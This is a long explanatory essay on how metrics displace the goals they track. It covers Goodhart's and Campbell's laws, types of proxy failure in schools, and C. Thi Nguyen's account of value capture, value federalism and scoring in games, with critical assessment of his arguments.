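# Metrics, scoring and judgement: how measures displace the goals they were meant to track

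## What metrics, proxies and targets are, and how they fail

A metric is a number that stands in for something people care about and cannot easily observe. Schools use test results to track learning, hospitals use waiting times, police forces use the share of crimes they solve, and AI companies use scores to train and compare AI systems. Institutions like metrics largely because they are easy to collect and outsiders can check them. But once consequences depend on a metric, people attend to the number and neglect the purpose behind it. People in many fields have noticed this problem since at least the 1950s. Its best-known name is Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

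A *goal* is what someone wants to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A school that teaches mathematics to eleven-year-olds wants them to be able to work with fractions, notice when an answer is absurd, and still do both next year. The school can't observe this learning directly, so it needs a *proxy*, something measurable that stands for the goal. It could use finished homework, hands raised in class, or the number of pupils who later choose more mathematics, but it settles on a test. A *metric* is a proxy in the form of a number produced by a fixed, repeatable procedure. The school has one if every pupil sits the same forty questions each June and every marker follows the same key.

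Suppose the district now pays teachers a bonus when the average mark passes 70. The average has become a *target*, a metric that someone uses to reward, punish or select people or systems. Haertel and Herman (2005), in *A Historical Perspective on Validity Arguments for Accountability Testing*, remark that holding schools to account by tests seems an obvious idea, because children go to school to learn and tests show who is meeting the standard. When the local paper prints "Hillside School: 71, good", the metric is also a *score*, a verdict on how well someone or something has done. The same 71 can be a metric, a target and a score at the same time, depending on who is using it and for what.

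*Judgement*, unlike a metric, involves weighing the particulars of a case without a rule that fixes the answer in advance. A teacher who has watched a boy all year may decide that he is ready for the harder class although he froze in the June test. Most schools mix judgement with metrics. The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of leaving judgement out, deciding by numbers alone and ignoring whatever has no number. Daniel Yankelovich named it in a 1971 speech after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War. McNamara took the count of enemy dead as a sign of progress, and reportedly struck the feelings of rural Vietnamese off his list of measures because nobody could measure them.

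### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, was talking about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't do so directly, so they tried to control it through a monetary aggregate. This is the total amount of money in an economy under a particular definition, such as cash plus current accounts, or those plus savings deposits. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with prices.

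In Britain this followed a large reform in May 1971, when the Bank of England moved from direct controls on banks to interest rates and trading in the markets (Goodhart, *Competition and Credit Control*). Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a paper he first gave in Sydney in 1975, calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the statistical relationships had broken down, both in Britain and in other countries. In a later account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he concedes that the oil shock and the boom and bust in property would have done some damage anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns looked worst in the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

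Goodhart therefore remarked in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He says he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

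The relationship collapses because financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset, according to a reference book quoted on a University of Cambridge page about Goodhart's law. If the authorities restrict one type of deposit, banks can sell their customers something that serves the same purpose but falls outside the definition. The official total then changes as the authorities want, without affecting spending or prices. Goodhart adds that the authorities also want to announce success, so they may ignore the banks' manipulation of the result when they notice it.

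Chance could also explain at least part of what Goodhart saw. If a central bank compares several aggregates and picks the one with the best record, some of that record is luck that won't carry over. The chosen aggregate would then tend to fall further short of its past record than the others, even if no banker reacted to anything. We can't tell this apart from the effect of pressure using Goodhart's observation as he reports it.

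Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist, arrived at a similar claim from evaluating social programmes. Much of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) argues for better measurement, including more random assignment of people to programmes. Late in the paper, he offers two "pessimistic laws" about indicators that carry consequences, which people usually quote as one. The first is that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that greater use also makes the indicator more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

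Campbell's police example shows corruption of both the measure and the process it monitors. Some American departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupts the measure. Campbell also cites Jerome Skolnick's work, which reports that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false, so the practice corrupted justice as well as the clearance rate. Campbell thought the same problem occurred in schools. Achievement tests may be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", he wrote, but once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching too.

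Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal". Opponents of standardized testing often cite him. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, objects that they partly misread him, because he thought measuring progress was essential and wanted people to reduce the distortion. The paper supports the institute's reading. In it, he asks for outside evaluators and watchdogs, and for several imperfect indicators instead of one, though he notes that an earlier writer doubted that using several would help.

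The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her essay on the spread of auditing through British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places it on page 308, in a remark about examinations. Her example is the "2.1", the upper-second-class degree. The more everybody expects a student to get one, the less it reveals about the student who has it. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, whose *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) had already stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Goodhart credits Strathern with the popular wording.

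The short version also claims more than Goodhart did. He said that a relationship between two quantities would *tend* to collapse. Hoskin and Strathern dropped "tend" and extended the claim to measures of any kind. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* with Strathern's sentence, then point out that the failure is often only partial. That seems right, since a test can get somewhat worse under pressure and still be worth giving.

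There is a small dispute over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. The Reserve Bank of Australia dates Goodhart's Sydney conference to July 1975, and both papers reached print in 1976. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says without that qualification that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently. Jeffery Rodamar, who made the case for Campbell in 2018, traces versions of his law back to 1969. On the whole Campbell has the better claim, although the 1974 date alone doesn't settle it because that version of his paper may have lacked the famous passage.

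The problem was known before either of them described it. Campbell's own paper cites a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures, as well as studies of Soviet factories from the same decade. A nail factory made the largest nails when planners judged its output by weight, and the smallest when they judged it by the number of nails.

### Three failures in one school

Manheim and Garrabrant worry that people use "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning is no longer clear. In the school's case, it could refer to at least three different problems.

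One is a failure of measurement, in which the test stops tracking what the children know. This can happen even when nothing depends on the marks. Suppose the school pays no bonuses and publishes no results, but keeps the same forty questions for ten years while the syllabus moves on to probability and data. Or suppose many new pupils arrive who are good at mathematics but still learning English, so the word problems now mostly measure reading. In both cases, no teacher has changed a lesson to suit the test, and nobody thinks marks are the point of school. The test no longer fits the syllabus or the pupils, and the school needs a new one.

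In a failure of incentives, teachers move their effort to whatever is rewarded. Say the district pays a bonus for each pupil who reaches 50. Teachers soon learn that extra help can earn them a bonus for a child on 45 but not for one on 20 or 90, so they spend their afternoons with the children on 45. Each child's mark can still be a fair measure of what that child knows, but the pass rate now makes the school look better than it is. The teachers needn't have changed their minds about education, and many may think the scheme is stupid. Campbell describes the same behaviour in an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who needed the most help. A better test wouldn't help the child on 20, because the bonus would still draw teachers' effort to the children on 45.

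Teachers or pupils may also change their values and come to think that the test result is what education is for. This can happen even when there is no bonus and the test is good and up to date. For example, a girl who used to enjoy puzzles might get a chart of her marks and, by spring, think the point of mathematics is to keep the line going up. She may do the same work as before and learn just as much from it, and her marks may be accurate. But if a careless marker gave her ten extra points, she would now count it as a real success, though a year ago she wouldn't have cared.

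Researchers call it *surrogation* when people treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. In an example from the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019), a firm tracks its progress with customer surveys, and its employees forget about the service and conclude that the strategy is to get high scores. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term *value capture* describes something deeper, in which a person adopts a simplified statement of a value from outside, without adapting it, and lets it dominate her reasoning.

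A teacher who wants a bonus and a teacher who has come to care about the pass rate for its own sake behave in much the same way. One way to tell them apart is to cancel the bonus. If the teachers turn back to the children scoring 20 and 90 next term, they were responding to the money. If they keep seeking out children scoring 45, they may care about the pass rate itself or may be acting out of habit, so this kind of evidence is hard to interpret.

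These problems also worsen one another. A district that pays for higher average marks will get drilling on past papers, and perhaps some altered answer sheets, so marks rise faster than knowledge and the test becomes a less accurate measure of it. A few years later, the school has young teachers who have never seen the subject taught any other way. John and colleagues propose a single mechanism behind many such cases, which they call proxy failure: whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. This explains well how bad incentives ruin a measurement, but it doesn't cover the test that went stale with no reward attached, or the girl with the chart, who can change what she wants while the test stays accurate.

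People disagree about which of these problems matters most. Nguyen puts the change of values first. He thinks the worst thing a metric can do is replace what people cared about, and they may not notice the loss. Many economists put the failure of incentives first. They see a target as an imperfect incentive, and think that someone who understands how it fails can often design a better one. Psychologists who study the accuracy of judgement start with the failure of measurement, and they look for it in teachers as well as in tests. A teacher's opinion of a pupil is also a measurement of what the pupil has learned, and it may be less accurate than a forty-question test and less accurate than the teacher believes.

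## The view that metrics replace people's values

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a long trip around Europe that a relative of Nguyen's had planned with two friends, John and Shelley. The relative was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their step goals for the day. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was the only clear number they had.

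This is his opening example of value capture, which he says happens under three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, which is usually simple, standardized or numerical.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the part of life it concerns.

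The writer Ian Leslie discusses the preprint in *Seduced By The Machine* (2023) and finds Nguyen "slightly vague" about what values are. Leslie takes the word to mean the things people care about most and aim for, which is close enough for the argument.

The third condition is the most difficult. The outside version has to become the person's main source of reasons for acting, and she has to use it exactly as she found it. Nearly everyone gets their first values from parents, friends or a religion, and Nguyen does not object to that as long as they later adjust them. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still loved exactly what she loved in it. The definition applies even when the person consents, so someone who buys a Fitbit hoping that the step count will replace her own goals is captured if it does. Groups can be captured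 too. A philosophy department may agree that it wants to foster curiosity, then base its daily decisions on student evaluation scores because those are the figures available.

In what Nguyen calls *wholesale capture*, a person's whole idea of what she values changes. For example, she went into a career for joy but now cares only about the money, and would say so. In *application capture*, she still describes her values in the old words, so asking her about them wouldn't reveal a change, but she now uses a metric to judge whether she has lived up to them. Nguyen's example is an academic who says throughout his career that he cares about truth and understanding. He nevertheless judges an article's success by its citations and its journal's ranking, and he starts writing more articles like the ones that did well.

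Nguyen describes a similar experience of his own in an interview in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*. He entered philosophy for the large questions about the meaning of life, but became obsessed with journal and department rankings and ended up writing philosophy that bored him in order to climb them.

Nguyen excludes many cases that look like value capture. Suppose a woman wants to feel better in her body after years at a laptop. That wish is hard to act on day to day, so she buys a Fitbit and aims for steps. After a few months she asks herself whether she feels less stiff and clumsy, and depending on the answer she keeps the device, drops it or adds another goal. She uses steps as a proxy and remains in control of it. Another example is a student who wants to work on immigration reform. She knows that a highly ranked law school would give her influence, but she accepts a somewhat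 lower rank for a school that will teach her more about activism. She takes the ranking into account, whereas a student whose values had been captured would go to the highest-ranked school that admitted her.

On an ordinary day, the woman who controls her proxy and a woman with application capture may both walk 10,000 steps and say they do it for their health. They differ in what they would do if the walking began to hurt their knees. Value capture is therefore hard to observe, and one condition can also turn into the other. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

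### The tailoring argument

Nguyen says that many people find such cases horrifying but struggle to explain why. He doesn't rest his argument on the obvious explanation, that captured people have lost some autonomy, because people often buy Fitbits, or use language apps that award points, to overcome their own weakness of will, which looks like a gain in autonomy. An earlier version of the paper did explain the harm as a violation of autonomy, but he abandoned the attempt after reading work on relational autonomy, especially by feminist critics of the idealized, self-sufficient individual. If everyone's values have social sources, a theory has to explain which outside influences undermine autonomy and which don't, and he is undecided about whether anyone can do this. The published abstract still describes captured people as outsourcing "a core process of our autonomy", which suggests a different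 argument from the one he makes.

Nguyen's argument is about whether a goal suits the person pursuing it. It draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997), which describes how people learn from experience what to value. A person adopts a goal for a while, such as running a faster marathon or writing more realistic characters in her novels, and sees what living with it is like. The goal probably suits her if she feels engaged and interested, but if she feels bored and listless, it probably doesn't and she should change it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the scale of difficulty, and he was miserable. He began to look for the most elegant climbs instead, tried to do them delicately, and came home feeling restored. Other climbers flourish when they pursue difficulty, and Nguyen had to try it to learn that it didn't suit him.

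Groups can learn in the same way. Nguyen, following the writer Jane Jacobs, suggests that city dwellers came to cherish privacy because they would be overwhelmed if every passer-by struck up a conversation. The same reserve might just be unfriendly in a village.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and groups tend to live better when their values suit their own temperament, culture and circumstances.
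2. They find out which values suit them largely by living under a value, noticing how it goes and adjusting it.
3. A captured person lives under a value as she found it and doesn't adjust it.
4. Institutions shape their metrics around their own need to count and compare, without regard to how her life goes under them.
5. So a person captured by an institutional metric will tend to live under a value that suits her less well than one she could have developed herself.

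This conclusion holds even if she chose the metric freely, because it concerns how well the value fits her. But Nguyen says value capture isn't always wrong, since a person may gain more from clarity and motivation than she loses in fit.

The second premise is open to doubt, because people can misread their own experience. Learning the violin is dull and discouraging for at least the first year, and a child who treated boredom as a sign of a bad fit would give up within a month. The conclusion also compares the metric with a value that the person *could* have developed, and some people wouldn't have developed one. Nguyen avoided most exercise for the first two decades of his life because he thought of it as pounding out miles on a treadmill to burn calories. He didn't get this idea from a fitness tracker, and a step count might have got him outdoors sooner.

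Another problem with the third premise is that a ready-made value sometimes suits the person who adopts it. Suppose a climber tries the difficulty scale, loves it and keeps it unchanged. If it dominates her climbing, she meets Nguyen's definition of value capture, yet she has done all the checking that Millgram recommends. The argument gives us more reason to worry about people who stop checking whether a value suits them than about people who leave a value unmodified.

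### Why Nguyen doubts that better metrics would help

Nguyen doubts that a device that measures more than the Fitbit would solve the problem. He thinks we are unlikely to find any institutional metric that is good to live by, because the features that make a metric useful to an institution make it a poor personal value. For this argument he relies mainly on Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a history of quantification, and James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998).

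Porter argues that numbers are easy to use in new settings because they have been stripped of their context. Nguyen illustrates this with grades. A teacher can write that an essay is original but hard to follow, and can give a future nurse different advice from a future lawyer. A reader needs to know something about the student and the course to make much use of such comments. A grade of B leaves out nearly all of this, so a stranger can use it. An admissions officer can sort every applicant by grade average and reject everyone below a cut-off, which nobody could do with thousands of pages of comments. In a history of American grading that Nguyen cites, Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt argue that early grades were low-stakes and differed from school to school, and that administrators and employers created the demand for standardized ones.

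Porter's history of land measurement shows the same trade-off. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, whereas an acre is the same size everywhere. If a king gives each of his soldiers a hide, they all get roughly the same living. If he gives each of them ten acres, one may grow rich while another can't feed his children. For this purpose the hide seems much the better measure. But only local people know enough about the soil, the weather and the movements of game to decide how much land a family needs on a particular hillside, so an official in a distant capital can't administer hides. Porter therefore thinks that as government becomes larger and more centralized, it inevitably moves from measures like the hide to measures like the acre.

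Scott describes the same change from the official's side. The officials of a "state", by which he means any large institution, including a corporation, can manage only what they can see, and they can see only what someone has put into a standard form they can process. Scott calls such information *legible*. Institutions need it even when their officials have no wish to dominate anyone. A charity with kind staff still has to train strangers to record the same things in the same way, add up the results across its offices and let auditors check them.

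An institution's metric is narrow because it leaves out much of what matters to a particular person but would mean little to people elsewhere. It is also rigid, because results would stop being comparable if everyone could adjust it. Someone who adopts the metric as her own value takes on both limitations, even though she doesn't need to compare results across offices.

This is persuasive about a metric that many people have to share, but less so about a Fitbit. A Fitbit doesn't have to produce comparable figures for a government ministry, and its maker could let each wearer choose what to track. Leslie grants that apps allow some individual adjustment but thinks it has to be crude because they serve millions of people. He may well be right about the apps he has in mind, but Porter's history of bureaucracies doesn't establish this claim about consumer products.

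*Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, an unsigned essay on adding game-like features such as points to ordinary life, may offer another reason to doubt that better metrics would help. The writer imagines a metric that captured all of someone's values, and suggests that maximizing it would still make her a kind of slave. The writer compares her to the moral saints in a 1982 paper by the philosopher Susan Wolf, who are so devoted to feeding the hungry that they never read a Victorian novel or play the oboe. The writer thinks this argument supports Nguyen's position and that he overlooked it. However, a metric that captured all of someone's values would presumably give her some credit for playing the oboe, so Wolf's example is better evidence against pursuing one good thing without limit.

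### Why people adopt metrics as their own

A person who has to use a metric at work could treat it as paperwork and keep it "at emotional arm's length", as Nguyen puts it. Nguyen offers several explanations for why so many people don't.

One is that numbers are easy to take in. Psychologists call how easy or hard information feels to process *cognitive fluency*, and they have found that people are more willing to accept a claim if it is familiar or in a more legible font. This habit makes some sense, since people usually find information easier to process in subjects they know well. But everyone is familiar with numbers, so Nguyen suspects that people trust them more than they should. A student may trust a printed ranking over her own vague sense that she would fit in at a certain school, because the ranking is easier to grasp. This is a reasonable extrapolation from findings about repetition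 and fonts. Nguyen develops the idea in an earlier essay, "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), where he argues that engineered simplicity can give people a false sense of understanding, which leaves them little reason to keep investigating.

Another explanation is that clear values are pleasant. In ordinary life it's hard to know what you want, weigh it against the other things you want, and tell whether you've got it. Games make all of this easy, and a metric can bring some of the same relief to work or exercise.

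Metrics also make it easier to justify yourself to other people. Nguyen gives the example of trying to explain why a sour cabbage casserole is so comforting on a bleak day. You may well fail, because the explanation depends on the life you have led. But if you and your colleagues all care about citations, you can explain an achievement to them with one number.

In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen adds that people can use metrics to avoid admitting that they made a choice. Porter had noticed that administrators like numbers partly because they can avoid responsibility for a decision by blaming the metric. Nguyen calls this *objectivity laundering*, by analogy with money laundering. Somebody decides what matters, puts the decision through a lot of arithmetic and presents the result as a plain fact. He thinks individuals do the same in their own lives,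 and compares value capture to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, in which people pretend to themselves that they have no choice.

People can make a value judgement look objective by including it in a calculation. In a 1948 cost-benefit analysis of American national parks, the analysts valued recreation at 12.5 cents per visitor per day. They could project the profits of local businesses fairly objectively, but the 12.5 cents was a figure somebody had chosen.

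Nguyen finds a similar decision in every discount rate, the rate at which an analyst reduces the value of future money. Suppose you can spend $1,000 on a chocolate factory and get back $1,100 next year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, next year's $1,100 is worth about $1,048 today, so you should invest. At 20 per cent it's worth about $917, so you shouldn't. (Nguyen gives $880, because he takes off a fifth instead of dividing by 1.2, but the conclusion is the same.) He says no rate is objectively correct. In practice, a private investor can choose a fairly good rate based on what she could earn elsewhere, so the point applies better to public projects with distant benefits than to private investments like this one.

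The other way is to replace a complicated quality with a simpler one that people can measure. A student once told Nguyen that fitness was objective because weight loss was measurable, and Nguyen asked when everyone had started to think that health meant weight loss. Bathroom scales may be perfectly accurate, but someone still chose weight as a proxy for health. Wine critics make a less obvious choice when they score wines without food because food would make their scores vary. For many people, much of the pleasure of wine is in how it goes with a meal. High scores raise sales, and Nguyen says winemakers have responded with more "fruit bombs", wines with big flavours that do well in tastings but usually don't interact with food in interesting ways.

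Health may have no single measure. Nguyen follows the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who thinks that what counts as healthy depends partly on a person's interests. An Olympic sprinter might accept pain in later life for a chance at a medal, while Nguyen wants knees that will let him keep climbing into his sixties. There are limits to this, since some injuries, such as crushed knees, are bad for anyone.

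Nguyen concludes that large-scale data is most useful for qualities that are stable across contexts, can be counted mechanically and involve no value decision. Antibiotics suit it well because they work in much the same way in most human bodies and a laboratory can check whether the bacteria have gone. Health and wine suit it poorly, although he accepts that rough measures of health help with whole populations. The condition that no value decision be involved is too strict if we take it literally, since even in a trial of antibiotics someone has to decide how much nausea is acceptable for a faster cure. We trust the result because most patients would make a similar decision, and that agreement seems a better test than the absence of any value decision.

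### Value swamping and value federalism

People can end up with badly fitting values even when they write the metrics themselves. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalized example from his own university, where the humanities departments united to resist budget cuts. They needed demands that the administration would understand and that a changing set of representatives could track for years. They settled on a quick 5 per cent increase in faculty posts and, in the longer term, a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked more creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests among the new staff. Perhaps everyone there cared about creativity, but nobody could track it, so it didn't become a target.

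Nguyen calls it *value swamping* when targets like these come to dominate the professors' own thinking about the humanities. Unlike in value capture, the people affected helped produce the shared version of the value, so they can shape it to some extent. But the larger the group, the more the shared version has to leave out whatever members can't explain to one another.

He thinks the loss of local detail is worth it for large projects such as slowing climate change or raising vaccination rates, where people have to agree on precise targets. He finds it much harder to see what anyone gains if the whole world pursues the same version of fitness, good music or family life. He proposes *value federalism*, by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others in a state or town. People would pursue some values in very large groups, some in small communities and some alone, and they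 would use a large group's targets only in that group's work.

The essay on gamification criticizes this in two ways. The writer asks why people would have an excessive preference for large-scale values in the first place, and doubts that scale is more than loosely related to whether a simple metric does more good than harm. Nguyen's answer to the question is that a metric that works for millions of strangers has to be easy to understand and easy to use in justifying oneself, and these qualities make people adopt it. But the doubt seems justified, because even when a single family awards its children points for chores, the points could suit the children badly.

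Federalism also gives little practical guidance on how to limit large-scale values to their proper role. In Audible's interview *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, Nguyen says he worries that people will stop choosing their own scoring systems and let large institutions do it for them. Yet when he asks near the end of *The Score* whether a person can stop playing somebody else's game, he answers, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

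### Didn't the person already choose?

The essay on gamification also objects that Nguyen overlooks the point at which people reflect on their values. A person can do this when she decides to buy a Fitbit and set it up, just as someone can decide once to eat the same breakfast every day and not have to think about it each morning. The essay suggests that relying on the metric isn't morally problematic if she adopted it willingly and checks periodically that her reasons still hold.

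Nguyen can agree with nearly all of this. A person who keeps checking her reasons is using a proxy under her own control, which his account of value capture already excludes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many people keep checking, and the writer concedes that many may be too lazy for the most valuable kinds of reflection. Nguyen told Science Friday that when he started dieting, climbing and doing philosophy, he could mostly ignore the scoring systems nearby, but he gradually came to care about the scores directly. Leslie compares this to a founder who hires a ruthless finance director to cut costs and finds a year later that the director is running the company.

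Millgram's account supports a stronger reply. If people learn what to value by living under a value, then a woman buying a Fitbit doesn't yet have the evidence she most needs. However hard she thinks in the shop, she can't know how six months of step goals will affect her. Breakfast is different, because next month's will be much like today's. Her consent also gives her little control over the details. Nguyen compares it to accepting a phone's licence agreement, where you have to accept all of the terms or none.

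Philosophers are having a similar argument about AI. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, worry that people's values may change without their noticing when they interact with AI systems. Aboodi replied that this might be a problem if it came from manipulation, but isn't an independent problem. Buijsman and colleagues disagree because they think such a change can alienate a person from her own identity.

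Nguyen's argument doesn't require that a captured person be manipulated or alienated. He thinks she can be wholehearted, energetic and fully identified with her work. This is a difficulty for him because, on Millgram's account, people can tell that a value suits them by their engagement and interest. By that standard, counting steps seems to suit a cheerful, energetic step-counter. Nguyen could reply that she might have been happier still, or that she no longer notices what she is missing. He explores something like the second possibility in separate work, but the tailoring argument by itself doesn't show that anything has gone wrong in her life.

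The philosopher Michael Ridge defends some forms of capture in *The Value of Value Capture*. According to a summary in Tampere University's *Value capture in gamification can help deal with addiction*, he thinks that Nguyen ignores a very wide variety of cases. Addiction is a hard case for the tailoring argument. A drinker who adjusted her values to what felt good each evening would keep drinking. If she counts sober days and lets that number dominate, the count helps her because she can't change it to suit how she feels that evening. Nguyen can accept this, since he never claimed that capture is always harmful. But it shows that a rigid value is sometimes better for a person than one she can easily adjust.

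### Is this an old conflict of interest under a new name?

Economists speak of a *principal-agent problem* when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own. For example, a shop wants its cashiers to work quickly, but the cashiers may not care. The essay on gamification mentions Target's "Checkout Game" as an attempt to align their interests. In the writer's view, Nguyen's warning about institutional metrics is in some ways the same problem in richer philosophical language. The principal and agent can also be the same person at different times, as when someone buys a Fitbit in January to control what she does in March.

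The best reply is that the simplest version of the economic problem takes the agent's wants as fixed, whereas a captured cashier has come to want the fast time itself. The humanities campaign is even harder to fit into the economic account, because the professors set their own targets. Nguyen's argument also doesn't require anyone's interests to conflict. A charity that wants only to help its clients would still need metrics too coarse for them to live by. The essay concedes quite a lot by accepting that the problem can arise whatever an institution's motives.

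The objection works better against some of Nguyen's examples. In *The Score*, as Sanders quotes him in *The Magpie 4*, he says nobody forces philosophers to follow their profession's rankings, which are two websites with no official authority. But if hiring committees look at those websites, a young philosopher who cares nothing for prestige still has a good reason to climb the rankings. As with the teachers and their bonus, we can't tell from her behaviour alone whether her values have changed.

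In *Metrics create hermeneutical injustice*, Henderson complains that Nguyen doesn't specify how general his claims are. The title is a sentence from *The Score*. Hermeneutical injustice is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for what people suffer when they lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women did before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment. People accept that "mosquitos carry West Nile virus" although many mosquitos don't, and a sentence about what "metrics" do could likewise be true of nearly all metrics or only some of them. Similarly, the claim that metrics capture people's values might be true of most people who wear a Fitbit or only of a few like John and Shelley. The tailoring argument gives us a reason to regret value capture when it happens, but it can't show how often it happens.

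## Why points free players in games and constrain people at work

Nguyen distrusts step counts and journal rankings but loves board games, almost all of which keep score. His book *The Score* is largely an attempt to explain the difference. Henderson, in *The games we want to be playing*, quotes the book's central question of why mechanical scoring systems bring so much joy in games yet "drain the life out of everything" when institutions use them.

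### What makes something a game

In *The Elements of Sport*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) gives the four-part definition of playing a game that Nguyen builds on. A foot race shows all four parts. The runners have a goal that can be described without mentioning racing, which is to cross a line on the ground before the others do. They pursue it by limited means, running around the track. The rules forbid more efficient means, like cutting across the infield or tripping the person in front. The runners accept these rules only because there would be no race without them. Suits calls this acceptance the *lusory attitude*, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. His shorter version, which he says is only approximately accurate, is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

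A runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first without winning the race. In Suits's boxing example, shooting your opponent through the head will keep him down for a count of ten, but it doesn't win the match.

The players' attitude separates a game from red tape. Suits imagines a man called Smith who wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert. The quickest way is through B, but there is a rule against it. B is safe, so Smith starts a petition to get rid of the rule. Jones, who is also going from A to C, refuses to sign. He has no particular interest in being at C, but wants to get there before Robinson without going through B. Smith and Jones face the same rule, but it only gets in Smith's way, because he never agreed to race. A cashier whose manager times her at the till may be in much the same position as Smith.

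Suits thinks people play games to use capacities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use. A good golf swing, for instance, is useful only in golf. Nguyen accepts most of this, but he thinks Suits's definition fits only one important kind of game. Children playing make-believe, for example, may have no obstacle to overcome.

### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

A player's *goal* is what she aims at during the game, while her *purpose* is her reason for playing. In *Games* (2020), Nguyen gives the example of playing charades with friends, where his goal is to win and his purpose is to have fun. He has to try to win for the game to be fun, but he doesn't have to succeed. If he competes so fiercely that everyone else is miserable, he may win without achieving his purpose.

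Players differ in how the goal of a game relates to their purpose in playing it, even when they are opponents in the same chess game. In what Nguyen calls *achievement play*, a player wants to win for its own sake or for what winning brings, as a professional poker player wants the money. In *striving play*, a player takes on the desire to win for the sake of the struggle.

Nguyen argues that people can try hard to win a game without mainly caring about winning, though a sceptic might suspect that those who say they don't care are just being polite. He and his wife took up racquetball to keep fit. On court he tries as hard as he can to beat her, but he would turn down free lessons, because he would get much better than her and the matches would be dull for both of them. Someone who mainly wanted to win would take the lessons. He also points to party games such as Telephone, in which players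 whisper a message around a circle and laugh at what comes out at the end. Players enjoy the failure, but it's only funny if everyone honestly tried to pass the message on.

Striving players also have to put their purpose out of mind for a while. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, who kept slipping him extra cash because he was enjoying the game and wanted it to go on. That is reasonable if the struggle is the point, but a player who thinks like that all the time can't become absorbed in trying to win. Nguyen therefore says that players take on a *disposable end*, a goal that feels final during the game but that they can drop afterwards "without doing significant damage" to their lasting values, as he puts it in a definition quoted by Elisabeth Camp.

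Philosophers disagree about what makes the struggle of playing a game worthwhile. Hurka (2022), reviewing *Games*, says that getting a ball in a hole is trivial, so any value must come from the process, specifically from meeting a difficult challenge. Nguyen thinks this understates the value of games, since curing cancer is also difficult and produces a cure as well. He gives more weight to the beauty of a player's own actions, such as a climber's graceful solution to an awkward sequence of holds.

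This disagreement affects how we should judge points at work. If the value lies in difficulty, a hard sales quota could offer much the same value as a hard climb. On Nguyen's view it probably couldn't, because designers can fit a game's obstacles to its players and nobody fits a quota that way. In *Super Mario Brothers*, for example, Mario can jump just far enough to clear the chasms. *A Philosopher’s Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Rothfeld, 2026) quotes a line from *The Score* describing game scores as "tuned to produce interesting, satisfying, delightful action", but managers usually set quotas for other purposes.

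### When a score does little harm

The main difference Nguyen sees between scoring in games and scoring at work is choice, according to Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026). People choose to play a game and can step back to ask whether it was worth the effort. 99% Invisible's *The Score* adds that players control a game's definition of success, and that they play inside what the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga called a *magic circle*, a boundary that separates their actions from ordinary life. For example, a friend who lies to you in a bluffing game hasn't betrayed you.

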